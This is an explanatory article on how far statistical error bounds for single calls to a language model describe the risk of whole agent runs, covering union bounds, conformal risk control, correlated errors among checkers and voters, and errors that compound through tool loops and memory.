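# How far per-call statistical guarantees describe the risk of deployed AI systems with tools, memory and loops

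## What does a per-call guarantee promise, and what does an agent add to the model?

A per-call guarantee is a statistical bound on how often an AI model gives a faulty answer to a single request. Testers draw a sample of requests, count the faulty answers and calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. The method treats the model as a fixed device that takes an input and returns an output. This is close to accurate for a language model that labels documents or answers single questions.

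Many deployed AI systems are *agents*, which call a model many times on one task, act on the outputs through software tools and feed the results back to the model. A *call* is one request to the model and the output it returns. A *run* is everything the system does on one task, from the first input to the last action. An agent's operator cares about faulty runs and the damage they do, so a bound on faulty calls is useful only to the extent that it also applies to runs. That depends on what the bound covers and how much of it still holds when engineers build a system around the model.

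### The model as a fixed map

A large language model with fixed weights is a mathematical function. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a map from a context, which is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), to a probability distribution over the next token. Software samples one token from that distribution, appends it to the context and repeats until the output ends. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context before it, so the model also maps each context to a distribution over complete outputs.

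Two calls with the same prompt can therefore end differently. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, does not eliminate failures. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), repeated calls to a small open model still failed about 5.5% of the time at temperature zero.

To get a failure rate, testers also need a judge: a procedure that labels an output 1 if it has the fault and 0 if it does not. Nazeri and colleagues allow a blacklist of words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and they bound the probability of a 1 for a single fixed prompt. A guarantee for a model in use has to cover variety in the prompts as well. In full:

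> For an input x drawn from a distribution D, and an output y drawn from the model's distribution given x, the probability that y has fault E is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

Here ε is an upper bound on the model's average failure rate over D, and δ is the maximum probability, over random test samples, that this bound is too low. Because ε bounds an average, the model could fail every time on one kind of input and still meet an ε of 0.1%, provided that kind makes up no more than one input in a thousand.

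### What the statement fixes

The statement fixes four things: the input distribution, the unit, the fault and the way testers drew their cases.

A clean test bounds harm only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an extreme case in which the inputs that trigger harm are a tiny fraction of the test distribution but nearly all of the deployment distribution. The model can then pass the test and fail almost every time in use. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, also compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries were ordinary traffic, however, and attackers' prompts may well resemble the benchmarks more closely.

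A per-call guarantee uses one call as its unit, which is easy to lose track of. Kaur cites the model card of Claude 2, an earlier model from the AI company Anthropic, which reported four flagged cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the rate per response can't be calculated from the published count, even though responses are what users receive. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give a clearer example from systems in which one model passes hard queries to the next. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 queries and gets two of those 10 wrong, its error rate is 20% per accepted answer and 2% per query.

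The statistics also work for units larger than a single call. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) counted each complete cycle of drafting and correcting as one case. It found no failures in 604 cases and put the failure rate below about 0.5% for the mixture it tested.

A comparison between models can depend on which faults count as failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 outputs from each model on the same 90 prompts. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its outputs and Gemma in almost none, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14%. The gap between their failure rates therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

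How much evidence a test provides also depends on how testers chose the cases. Test suites often contain families of prompts written from one template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family tends to handle the rest. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, Kaur finds that the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal size.

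Even when cases are independent, we still need to specify what population they represent. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A per-call guarantee is a claim about the wider population, where the uncertainty is larger because it includes the chance involved in which questions were selected for the benchmark.

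### Where the number comes from

The simplest bound comes from a test in which no call produces a fault. If the true fault rate is p, the probability that n independent calls are all fault-free is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. Any higher fault rate would have produced at least one fault more than 95% of the time, so 3,000 fault-free calls give a 95% upper bound of 0.1%.

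Medicine has used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. Kaur applies it to AI tests, where it gives a bound of 0.57% after 520 prompts without a fault and 0.14% after 2,100. The two-sided interval that Nazeri and colleagues use is a little looser, about 3.7/n at the same confidence. One fault among 3,000 calls would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

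The result is an upper bound, and the true failure rate may be far lower. A model that fails once in a million calls would most likely also get a bound of 0.1% from this test. Tighter bounds require many more calls. Bounding the rate at one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 calls without a failure.

Conformal prediction suits models that err too often to complete a test without mistakes. It returns a set of candidate answers that omits the right one no more often than a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure for a classifier. A developer sets aside, say, 500 labelled cases not used in training and scores each as one minus the probability the model gave the correct label. For an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 451st smallest score. On a new case, the developer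 scores every possible label the same way and keeps those at or below the threshold. The resulting set contains the right label at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is, though a poor model's sets are too large to be useful.

This works under one assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 500 old cases and the new one would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy it. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains that the new case is then equally likely to take any rank among the 501 scores. Its score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability 451/501, just over 90%.

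Conformal risk control extends the idea from missing answers to other kinds of loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a system with an adjustable setting λ, where a higher λ means more caution. In an automated payment system, λ could be the confidence that a request must exceed before the software executes it, with all other requests going to a person. The loss is 1 if the software executes a wrong request and 0 otherwise. The method picks the smallest λ for which

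(sum of losses on the n held-out cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss and α the target. The added B stands in for the worst that the next, unseen case could bring. With 2,999 held-out cases and a target of 0.1%, the rule tolerates a setting that let two wrong requests through, and rejects one that let through three. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The loss must also never rise as the setting becomes more cautious. If it can, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss may come arbitrarily close to B.

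Both conformal guarantees are averages over the held-out cases as well as the new one, so unlike a test-set bound, they don't promise with confidence 1 − δ that the limit holds for a particular held-out set. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the share of polyp tissue that an image model missed, with a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean loss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded the target. Averaging over new cases can hide larger differences, since 90% coverage overall is compatible with 100% coverage on the easiest 80% of cases and 50% on the rest.

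### Building an agent around the model

All of these methods hold the model fixed. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states this condition explicitly and assumes exchangeability given the model's training data. An agent can easily keep its model fixed, but the rest of the setting is harder to preserve. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes that setting as one input, one output, one correctness label for that output and roughly independent test data. Suppose engineers take a model that has passed a test of this kind, leave its weights unchanged and turn it into an assistant that pays a company's supplier invoices.

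The first thing an agent adds to the model is a **scaffold**, the software that builds the model's inputs, carries out its tool calls and determines when to call it again. The model now receives each invoice inside a template, along with company instructions and whatever else the scaffold adds. This changes the input distribution, and every later edit to the template changes it again. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, ask operators to document each change to a prompt, policy, tool or workflow and to retest whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer hold.

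**Tools** are functions that the scaffold runs when the model's output requests them, such as looking up a purchase order or sending a payment. They change how much harm an error can do. A reader may catch a wrong digit in a written answer, but the same error in a payment request moves money. A judge that only checks text for accuracy would score both errors the same. Lin and colleagues point out that a wrong but plausible tool argument can still return a result that looks valid, and the agent may then continue as if it were correct. They also distinguish easily reversed mistakes, such as opening the wrong file, from irreversible ones, such as emailing the wrong person. Tools also change the input distribution, because their results go into the context of the next call.

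With **retrieval**, the scaffold searches a store of documents and puts the matches into the model's context, so the input distribution depends on what is in the store. New contracts arrive, old price lists remain, and outsiders write some of the documents. Test cases drawn from last spring's store may therefore not represent current inputs. Retrieval can also produce faults that no single component shows. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, even though each part appears to have worked on its own.

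**Persistent memory** consists of notes that the system writes in one run and reads in later ones. A note about a supplier written while handling Tuesday's invoice can shape Thursday's payment, although the two invoices could otherwise count as separate cases. The order of the cases then matters, which puts exchangeability in doubt. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent may store a shaky guess and later retrieve it as a fact, and that entries that were true when written become outdated.

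The **loop** keeps calling the model, with its earlier outputs in the context, until the task is done. This affects all four things. The unit that matters becomes the run, because the company wants the right supplier to get the right sum and cares little about any one call. When testers may add up per-call rates over a run is a separate question. The inputs now include the model's own text. The fault becomes harder to define, since a bad lookup that a later call corrects may do no harm, and Lin and colleagues note that a step's correctness can depend on what happens later.

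The loop also reduces the effective sample size, because calls within an agent's run build on each other. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each building on the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. If testers collect 3,000 clean calls from 150 runs of 20 calls each, and the correlation within a run is 0.1, the correction for families of prompts shrinks the sample to about 1,030. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound on the per-call failure rate of roughly 0.3% instead of 0.1%. The figure is rough, since Kaur treats such substitutions as only a first-order approximation, but the correlation clearly loosens the bound.

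The weights have stayed the same, but the inputs, the unit and the fault that matters have changed. Official testing guidance partly accounts for these changes. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excluded agentic evaluations from the scope of its best-practice document. It considers many of the same practices applicable to agents, but lists agent reliability, scaffolding design and sandbox configuration as additional issues.

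### The invoice assistant

Suppose the assistant makes 20 calls per invoice and handles 500 invoices a month. It reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, checks the supplier's bank details, enters the amount in the accounts and requests the payment. It also keeps notes on each supplier for next time. Before release, testers ran the model on 3,000 independent single calls and found no errors, meaning that no output had a wrong figure, name or tool request. This gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the per-call error rate, at 95% confidence. The company's finance director has that number, but wants to know how often a payment will go to the wrong account or be for the wrong amount.

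## When do error rates for single calls bound the risk of a whole run?

Suppose the model's error rate on the calls inside real runs is no higher than the 0.1% bound from the test. An agent can easily violate this assumption, because many of its inputs depend on its own earlier outputs. Even if the assumption holds, the finance director still needs a way to work out the risk of a faulty run from the error rate per call.

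### Adding up the error rates

Call a run faulty if at least one of its calls is faulty. A faulty run then contains one or more faulty calls, so the probability of a faulty run cannot exceed the expected number of faulty calls per run. That expected number is the sum of the error rates of the individual calls. The result is the **union bound**:

P(at least one faulty call) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N ≤ Nε

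Here p_k is the probability that call k is faulty, N is the number of calls and ε is the bound on each call's error rate. Errors can depend on each other in any way. For an invoice that takes 20 calls, the risk is at most 20 × 0.1% = 2%. Across 500 invoices a month, the company should expect at most 10 faulty calls, and therefore at most 10 faulty invoices.

The 95% confidence carries over unchanged, because the calculation uses only one uncertain number. If testers had bounded the error rates of 20 kinds of call separately, at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one bound was too low could be as high as 100%. Each bound would need a stricter confidence level to keep the overall confidence at 95%.

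The union bound also holds when error rates differ between calls. If 19 of the calls never fail and the one that checks bank details fails 2% of the time, the average is still 0.1% and the sum is still 2%. But testers have to sample each kind of call in proportion to how often it occurs in runs, because a test that left out the call that checks bank details would miss every error.

If the true error rate were one in a million, which the test can't rule out, the company would see a faulty call only about once every eight years.

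Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves the union bound together with a slightly tighter one. Suppose each call's error rate is at most ε *given that no earlier call in the run was faulty*. The probability of a clean run is then a product of N factors, each at least 1 − ε, so

P(at least one faulty call) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^N

For the invoice this gives 1.98% instead of 2%. The condition is stronger than an ordinary error rate, which averages over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. If no run contained more than one error, the risk would be exactly 2%, just above the product bound. Li points out that ordinary conformal prediction doesn't automatically provide the conditional guarantee, but testers can aim for it by drawing their inputs from runs that have gone right so far. How the model behaves after its first error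 affects the damage but not the chance of a first error.

If errors are independent and every call has the same error rate ε, the product bound becomes an exact formula. At a true rate of 0.1%, the 10,000 calls in a month would all be correct about once in 22,000 months, so at least one error a month is nearly certain. Setting the success probability (1 − ε)^N equal to a chosen level s and solving for N gives the run length at which success falls to s:

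N = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε)

| Error rate per call | Longest run with 99% success | With 90% success | With 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 call | 10 calls | 68 calls |
| 0.1% | 10 calls | 105 calls | 692 calls |
| 0.01% | 100 calls | 1,053 calls | 6,931 calls |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. It also reports that step accuracy varies in practice and that models may correct their own mistakes, so measured success rates may not follow the formula.

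The union bound is vacuous once Nε reaches 1, since no probability exceeds 100%. At 0.1% per call, that happens at 1,000 calls, where the risk would be 63% if faults were independent. The bound stops being useful well before then. Keeping the risk of a run of N calls below 1% requires an ε of 0.01/N, and by the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 300N test calls without a fault. That is 6,000 calls for the invoice assistant and 300,000 for an agent that makes 1,000 calls per task. Testers could use the same number of calls for 300 complete runs. If all 300 were clean, this would directly bound the rate of faulty runs at 1%.

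### Runs of different lengths

Most agents decide during a run how many calls to make, but a modified union bound still applies. If every call made has an error rate of at most ε, whatever happened before it, then the expected number of faulty calls per run is at most ε times the average number of calls per run.

If ε is estimated from operating logs as faulty calls divided by all calls, multiplying it by the planned number of calls can understate the risk of a run, because errors cause retries that increase the total. Suppose 1,000 invoices need 20 calls each, and 100 of them contain one error, after which the agent makes 180 further calls per invoice, all correct, to recover. The logs then show 100 errors in 38,000 calls, or 0.26%. Multiplying by the planned 20 calls gives a risk of 5.3%, although 10% of the invoices had an error. Multiplying by the average of 38 calls per run gives the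 correct 10%.

Retries can also make the risk look too high. Suppose 990 invoices are each processed without error in 20 calls, while the other 10 each need 100 extra calls, all of them faulty. The logs then contain 1,000 errors in 21,000 calls. That averages one error per invoice, so the union bound on the chance that an invoice has any error is 100%, although only 1% of invoices had one. Counting faulty runs instead of faulty calls avoids both mistakes.

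A run can end well despite a faulty call. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 36.9% of successful runs contained errors. *MASIF* (2026) examined errors that multi-agent systems had absorbed without an obvious failure. In 20.3% of these cases, the agent that made the error corrected it immediately or in its next turn, and in another 14.3% it worked around the problem. When systems recover this often, an upper bound on the share of runs with any faulty call can be far above the share that end badly.

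The sum of the per-call error rates is an upper bound on the risk of a bad outcome, as long as every bad outcome involves at least one call that the judge would label faulty. The sum has to include the calls that combine other calls' results. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of a tax task, divided the same work among workers with narrower and narrower jobs. The two broadest arrangements produced 49 and 56 incorrect runs, and two intermediate ones produced 34 each. The narrowest produced 46, and in 39 of those the first failure came at the last step, where a worker had to reconcile the earlier results. Engineers who split a task into easier calls therefore can't assume that the total risk falls, and they need to measure the error rate of the reconciling call too.

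### Errors that fall on the same runs

The union bound covers the worst case, in which no run has more than one error. For 20 calls with an error rate of exactly 0.1% each, the risk that a run contains an error is then 2%. If errors always occur together, one run in 1,000 has 20 errors and the rest have none, so the risk is 0.1%. Every value in between is possible. Assuming independence gives 1.98%, so at error rates this low the assumption can understate the run's risk only slightly, but it can overstate it almost twentyfold.

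The expected number of faulty calls is 10 a month in every case. If the errors are spread out, the company gets 10 invoices a month with one mistake each. If they are bunched together, it gets one thoroughly wrong invoice every two months. Bunching can also extend across invoices. At the extreme, all 10,000 calls are wrong in one month out of 1,000, perhaps after a bad edit to the template, and none are wrong in the other 999. The per-call rate is the same for all these patterns, although a finance director would care a great deal about which one applies.

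Errors cluster in the same runs when some cases are hard at every step, as a blurred invoice might be. Li measured this in a two-stage system for detecting network intrusions. A language model sorted traffic into five categories and then, if the traffic was an attack, chose among four variants of that attack. A run failed if either stage's answer set left out the right answer. Each stage used conformal prediction with an error budget of 5%, so the union bound on the failure rate for a whole run was 10%.

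Li ran this design with six open models on two datasets. On average, both sets contained the right answer in 92.7% of cases, so the failure rate was 7.3%, below the 10% bound. One of the 12 model-dataset combinations had 89.4% coverage, slightly under the 90% target. The guarantee allows this because it holds on average over calibration sets.

The correlation between the two stages' errors was close to zero for all six models on one dataset (−0.04 to 0.05) but ranged from 0.15 to 0.78 on the other. When Li paired one model's first stage with a different model's second stage, the correlation on the second dataset barely changed (0.51 either way). It vanished when the cases were shuffled between stages, so the dependence came from the difficulty of the cases.

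An earlier version of the experiment produced an average correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.30. Li traced the difference to the labels. The second stage's label was just the first stage's label renamed, so the two stages were nearly bound to fail together. Anyone who measures dependence between an agent's steps could make the same mistake, for example by scoring "chose the right supplier" and "entered the right supplier number" as separate steps.

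With two stages, the measured overlap gives the exact risk, p₁ + p₂ − q, where p₁ and p₂ are the stages' failure rates and q is the probability that both fail. For longer chains, Li shows that adding the rates and subtracting the overlap of every pair gives a lower bound on the risk. For example, if three stages always fail together with probability p, the three rates add up to 3p and so do the three pairwise overlaps. The formula therefore gives zero when the true risk is p.

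Failure rates for single stages and pairs of stages don't determine the risk of a run with three or more stages, so no formula that uses only those rates can calculate it. Li proves this with two hypothetical systems that have the same rates but different overall risks. In both, each of three stages fails half the time, and each pair fails together 27% of the time (a correlation of 0.08).

| Number of stages that fail | System A | System B |
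|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| Exactly one | 0% | 69% |
| Exactly two | 69% | 0% |
| All three | 4% | 27% |
| **At least one** | **73%** | **96%** |

Independence would give 87.5%, between the two. Linking the stages into a tree and subtracting only the overlaps along its branches gives a valid upper bound. With three stages, this subtracts two of the three overlaps and gives 96% here. Li's measurements cover at most two stages, so how much such a bound would help on a 20-call agent is unknown.

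Proving that errors overlap also takes a lot of data. Li estimated the combined failure rate directly, with 95% confidence, from cases where both stages' results were known. With 397 test cases on one dataset and 109 on the other, the upper bound averaged 12.4%, worse than the 10% from simple addition. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, it averaged 8.6% and was below 10% for seven of the 12 combinations. The comparison is a little unfair to the direct estimate because it applies to the particular calibrated system, while the 10% is an average over possible calibrations. The number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true risk and the target, so halving the gap requires roughly four times as many cases.

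A union bound on the whole run depends on the error rates at each stage being right. When Li took first-stage classifiers calibrated on one of two datasets and ran them on traffic from the other, the answer sets missed the right category in all 2,000 cases, for all six models and in both directions. A union bound that used the original 5% error rate would have been worthless. Two of the models still ranked the right category first in more than 77% of cases in one direction. But the thresholds had been set on data where the models were almost certain, and their confidence never got that high on unfamiliar traffic. The failure was easy to see because 96% to 100% of the answer sets were empty.

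### When only one stage can be at fault

For some systems, such as the cascades that Sun and colleagues study, adding the error rates gives the exact risk. A query passes from model to model until one is confident enough to answer it, so at most one stage can accept a wrong answer to it. The stage risks therefore add up to the risk of the whole cascade if each stage's errors are counted as a share of all queries, even when the models' confidence scores are correlated.

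Sun and colleagues use this to divide a total risk budget among three models. Each stage must pass a check on its own held-out data before the cascade goes into use. Their main results use a budget of 0.45, so the expected share of queries with an accepted wrong answer is at most 45%. The observed shares were lower, at 16.7% on MMLU (general knowledge), 23.7% on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 35.0% on HellaSwag (everyday reasoning). Of the budgets tested, the smallest that passed were 35%, 30% and 40% respectively. These limits are too high for a task such as paying invoices, although the models were small and the method would allow tighter budgets with better ones.

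Splitting the budget between stages can make a cascade fail even when the stages' combined risk is within the total. On GSM8K with a total budget of 25%, the stages' corrected risks added up to only 18.2%, but the cascade failed because one stage had used 3.12% of the queries, above its allowance of 3.07%.

The definition of risk also leaves out some wrong answers. If no stage is confident enough, the cascade returns its most confident answer anyway, and a mistake in that answer counts as zero risk. Mistakes by the backup system, which takes over if a stage fails its check, also count as zero risk. This made little difference in the reported tests, where only three of 900 queries ended without an accepted answer, but a cascade that rarely accepted anything could meet its risk budget while giving many wrong answers. On all three benchmarks, the middle model used alone was cheaper and more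 accurate than the certified cascade. On GSM8K, it got 86.7% right, against 75.3% for the cascade.

The invoice assistant doesn't have this structure. Its calls all contribute to the same payment, and several can be wrong at once.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

Suppose the company adds two automatic checkers, and a payment to a wrong account goes through only if both miss it. Each checker misses 1% of wrong accounts. If their misses are independent, 0.01% of wrong accounts get past both. If they always miss the same cases, 1% get past both, and the second checker adds nothing. If they never miss the same case, none get past both. Given only the individual miss rates, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, so wrongly assuming independence here can understate the risk by a factor of 100.

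When errors tend to fall on the same runs, a chain of steps fails less often, because a single error is enough to spoil a run and the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. The same overlap makes a set of checkers fail more often, because the set fails only when every checker does. In Li's example, two components each fail 5% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.3. Compared with independence, the chance that at least one fails drops from 9.75% to 8.33%, while the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.67%.

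Language models' errors overlap, often by a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlation between more accurate models and between models that share a developer or base architecture. Choosing models from different developers seems to reduce the overlap only modestly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mix of benchmarks and measured an average error correlation of 0.53 within developers' model families and 0.46 between them.

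Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The correction for families of similar test prompts also applies to judges, and dividing nine by 1 + 8 × 0.39 gives about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while a majority vote of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. People also disagree on many of the items, and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 annotators, so the models may be less wrong than these numbers suggest. But even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

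Adding weaker models to a vote can make it less accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

As with chains, pairwise correlations aren't enough to work out how often a larger group fails together. Chen tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems and found that all 67 failed on 5.2% of them. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% rests on only 17 problems, but its 95% interval, from 3.0% to 8.1%, lies above the prediction. A mistake in the answer key could also inflate the figure, because it would count against every model at once. A company that relies on several checkers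 should measure how often they all miss the same planted error, because it can't calculate this from their separate records.

### Voting on every step

Redundancy can work extremely well when errors are close to independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in 1,000 moves, there would be essentially no chance of finishing without a mistake.

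Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate task. The model received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. The software repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival answer. For any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the rival k ahead. The winner has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This gives

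P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 99.9%, a lead of two votes would reduce the error rate to about one in a million per move, leaving a 35% chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of three would reduce it to about one in a billion, raising that chance to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

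The formula assumes that each vote is an independent draw and that every step has the same p. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step with an error in both runs. If errors were independent, the first two votes in the full run should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers reduced these double errors. One step still needed 18 votes before the right answer won, for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

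*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports error rates for OpenAI's o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces on each side, it takes only 168 moves. The model's error rate was near zero on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Voting can't help on those moves, because the wrong answer is the most likely to win. If a single call has a 40% chance of being right, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers that chance to 23%.

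An average error rate hides this problem. If one move in 168 fails 60% of the time and the others never fail, the average is 0.36% per move. The union bound gives 168 × 0.36% = 60%, which is exactly the risk without voting. With the same average, the voting formula for a lead of three gives a risk of less than one in 100,000, but the true risk with voting is 77%. The union bound needs only the average error rate, while voting requires every step to be right more often than wrong.

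Pushkin and Abbé solved larger puzzles by having the model plan several moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, since a wrong move often leads to a visible contradiction later. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces a side, while voting on isolated moves failed at smaller sizes. They also found that different models struggled with largely different moves, so a mixed group of models might do better on this puzzle than the benchmark results for judges and exam questions would suggest. For the invoice assistant, repeated votes would catch an occasional slip in copying a number. But if the scan is blurred and the model usually reads a 3 as an 8, voting would make the wrong account number more likely to be chosen.

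## Does the guarantee hold for inputs that the system produces itself?

The 2% bound on faulty invoices depends on the model erring no more often in real runs than in the test. But one mistake in a run can change the inputs to every later call, and the 3,000 independent test requests may not have included any inputs like these.

### How a loop changes the inputs

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, describes the usual agent loop with a simple rule:

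next context = current context + (the model's action, the tool's result)

The model's weights stay fixed, but its output on one context helps determine the next context. If the third call for an invoice retrieves the record of a different supplier with a similar name, the remaining 17 calls have that record in their context.

When a system's outputs become its later inputs, test calls and later calls are no longer exchangeable. The test calls were separate draws from one distribution, but the input to call 4 contains the output of call 3, so shuffling call 4 in with the test calls would change their joint distribution. A conformal threshold set on the test calls therefore has no guarantee on call 4. Li's classifiers lost their guarantee when the traffic came from a different source, but an agent can cause a similar shift by itself. Whole runs can still be exchangeable with each other if each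 one starts afresh.

How well a test captures the effect of a model's earlier errors depends on what the software puts into the context between steps. *TRACER* (2026), which studies how agents choose tools, uses two procedures. Under *teacher-forcing*, the software records the model's choice but continues with the correct one. A wrong choice therefore can't affect the next step, and the test measures the error rate only on correct histories. Under *free-running*, the model's own calls and reasoning stay in the context, so errors can compound.

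### Before and after the first error

Robotics researchers met this problem in *imitation learning*, where a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The program trains on situations the expert reached but then has to act in situations its own actions lead to. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the task's length.

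Suppose a learned policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in each situation, departs from the expert's choice in a fraction ε of the situations the expert reaches. The task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + εT²

The bound follows from comparing the policy and the expert when both start in the same situation and face the same chance events. Until the policy first departs from the expert's choice, both are in identical situations, so the measured error rate applies. The chance that the first departure comes at step t is at most the error rate at step t on the expert's situations. Summed over all T steps, the chance of any departure is at most Tε. After a departure, the policy may be in situations that the measurement never covered, and every remaining step could cost 1, so a departure adds at most T to the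 cost. The expected added cost is therefore at most Tε × T = εT².

The first part of this argument is the union bound again, and it requires the per-call guarantee to hold only on error-free histories. A guarantee measured on such histories therefore still bounds the chance that a run contains any error, but it does not cover the calls after the first error.

The table shows how much this can matter at an error rate of 0.1% on correct histories, assuming each call is equally likely to be the first to fail.

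| Calls per run | Runs with an error | Faulty calls per run if errors have no effect on later calls | Faulty calls per run if every later call also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 368 |

In both cases the company gets about 10 faulty invoices a month. But if errors spread to all later calls, those invoices contain about 104 faulty calls instead of 10. The error rate in the operating logs would then be about 1%, ten times the bound from the test, even though the test was sound.

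The extra factor of T matters to the finance director only if harm can accumulate over a run. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives a more general bound of RTε, up to a constant, where R is the most that a whole run can lose. If a run either pays correctly or doesn't, R is 1 and the bound is Tε, without the extra factor. If each faulty call can send another email or corrupt another record, R grows with T and the bound grows with T².

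Quadratic growth does occur in some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence task in which each prediction uses the previous one as input. The paper's formula for the expected number of mistakes is the same as for tracking whether a count is odd or even, where one slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip cancels it. At an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 284 expected mistakes in 1,000 steps.

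For language models, the argument also depends on wording, because two correct outputs can be worded differently and the wording becomes part of the next input. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a strong model corrected a small web agent's failed runs. The corrections had several times the perplexity of the agent's own text, so the agent would have been much less likely to write them. Test histories written by people or by another model may therefore differ from the agent's own even when both are free of errors. This is another reason to draw test inputs from the agent's own runs, up to the first error in each.

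### Measuring errors on the system's own inputs

Testers can also include the calls made after an error. Ross and colleagues prove that if ε is the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If the expert can't undo the damage, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then εT² again. In the invoice assistant, u is small for a misread total that a later call can check against the scan, and large for a payment to a stranger's account.

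The same paper introduced DAgger, a training method based on this result. The learner attempts the task, an expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Repeating this builds up training data for the situations the learner's own mistakes lead to.

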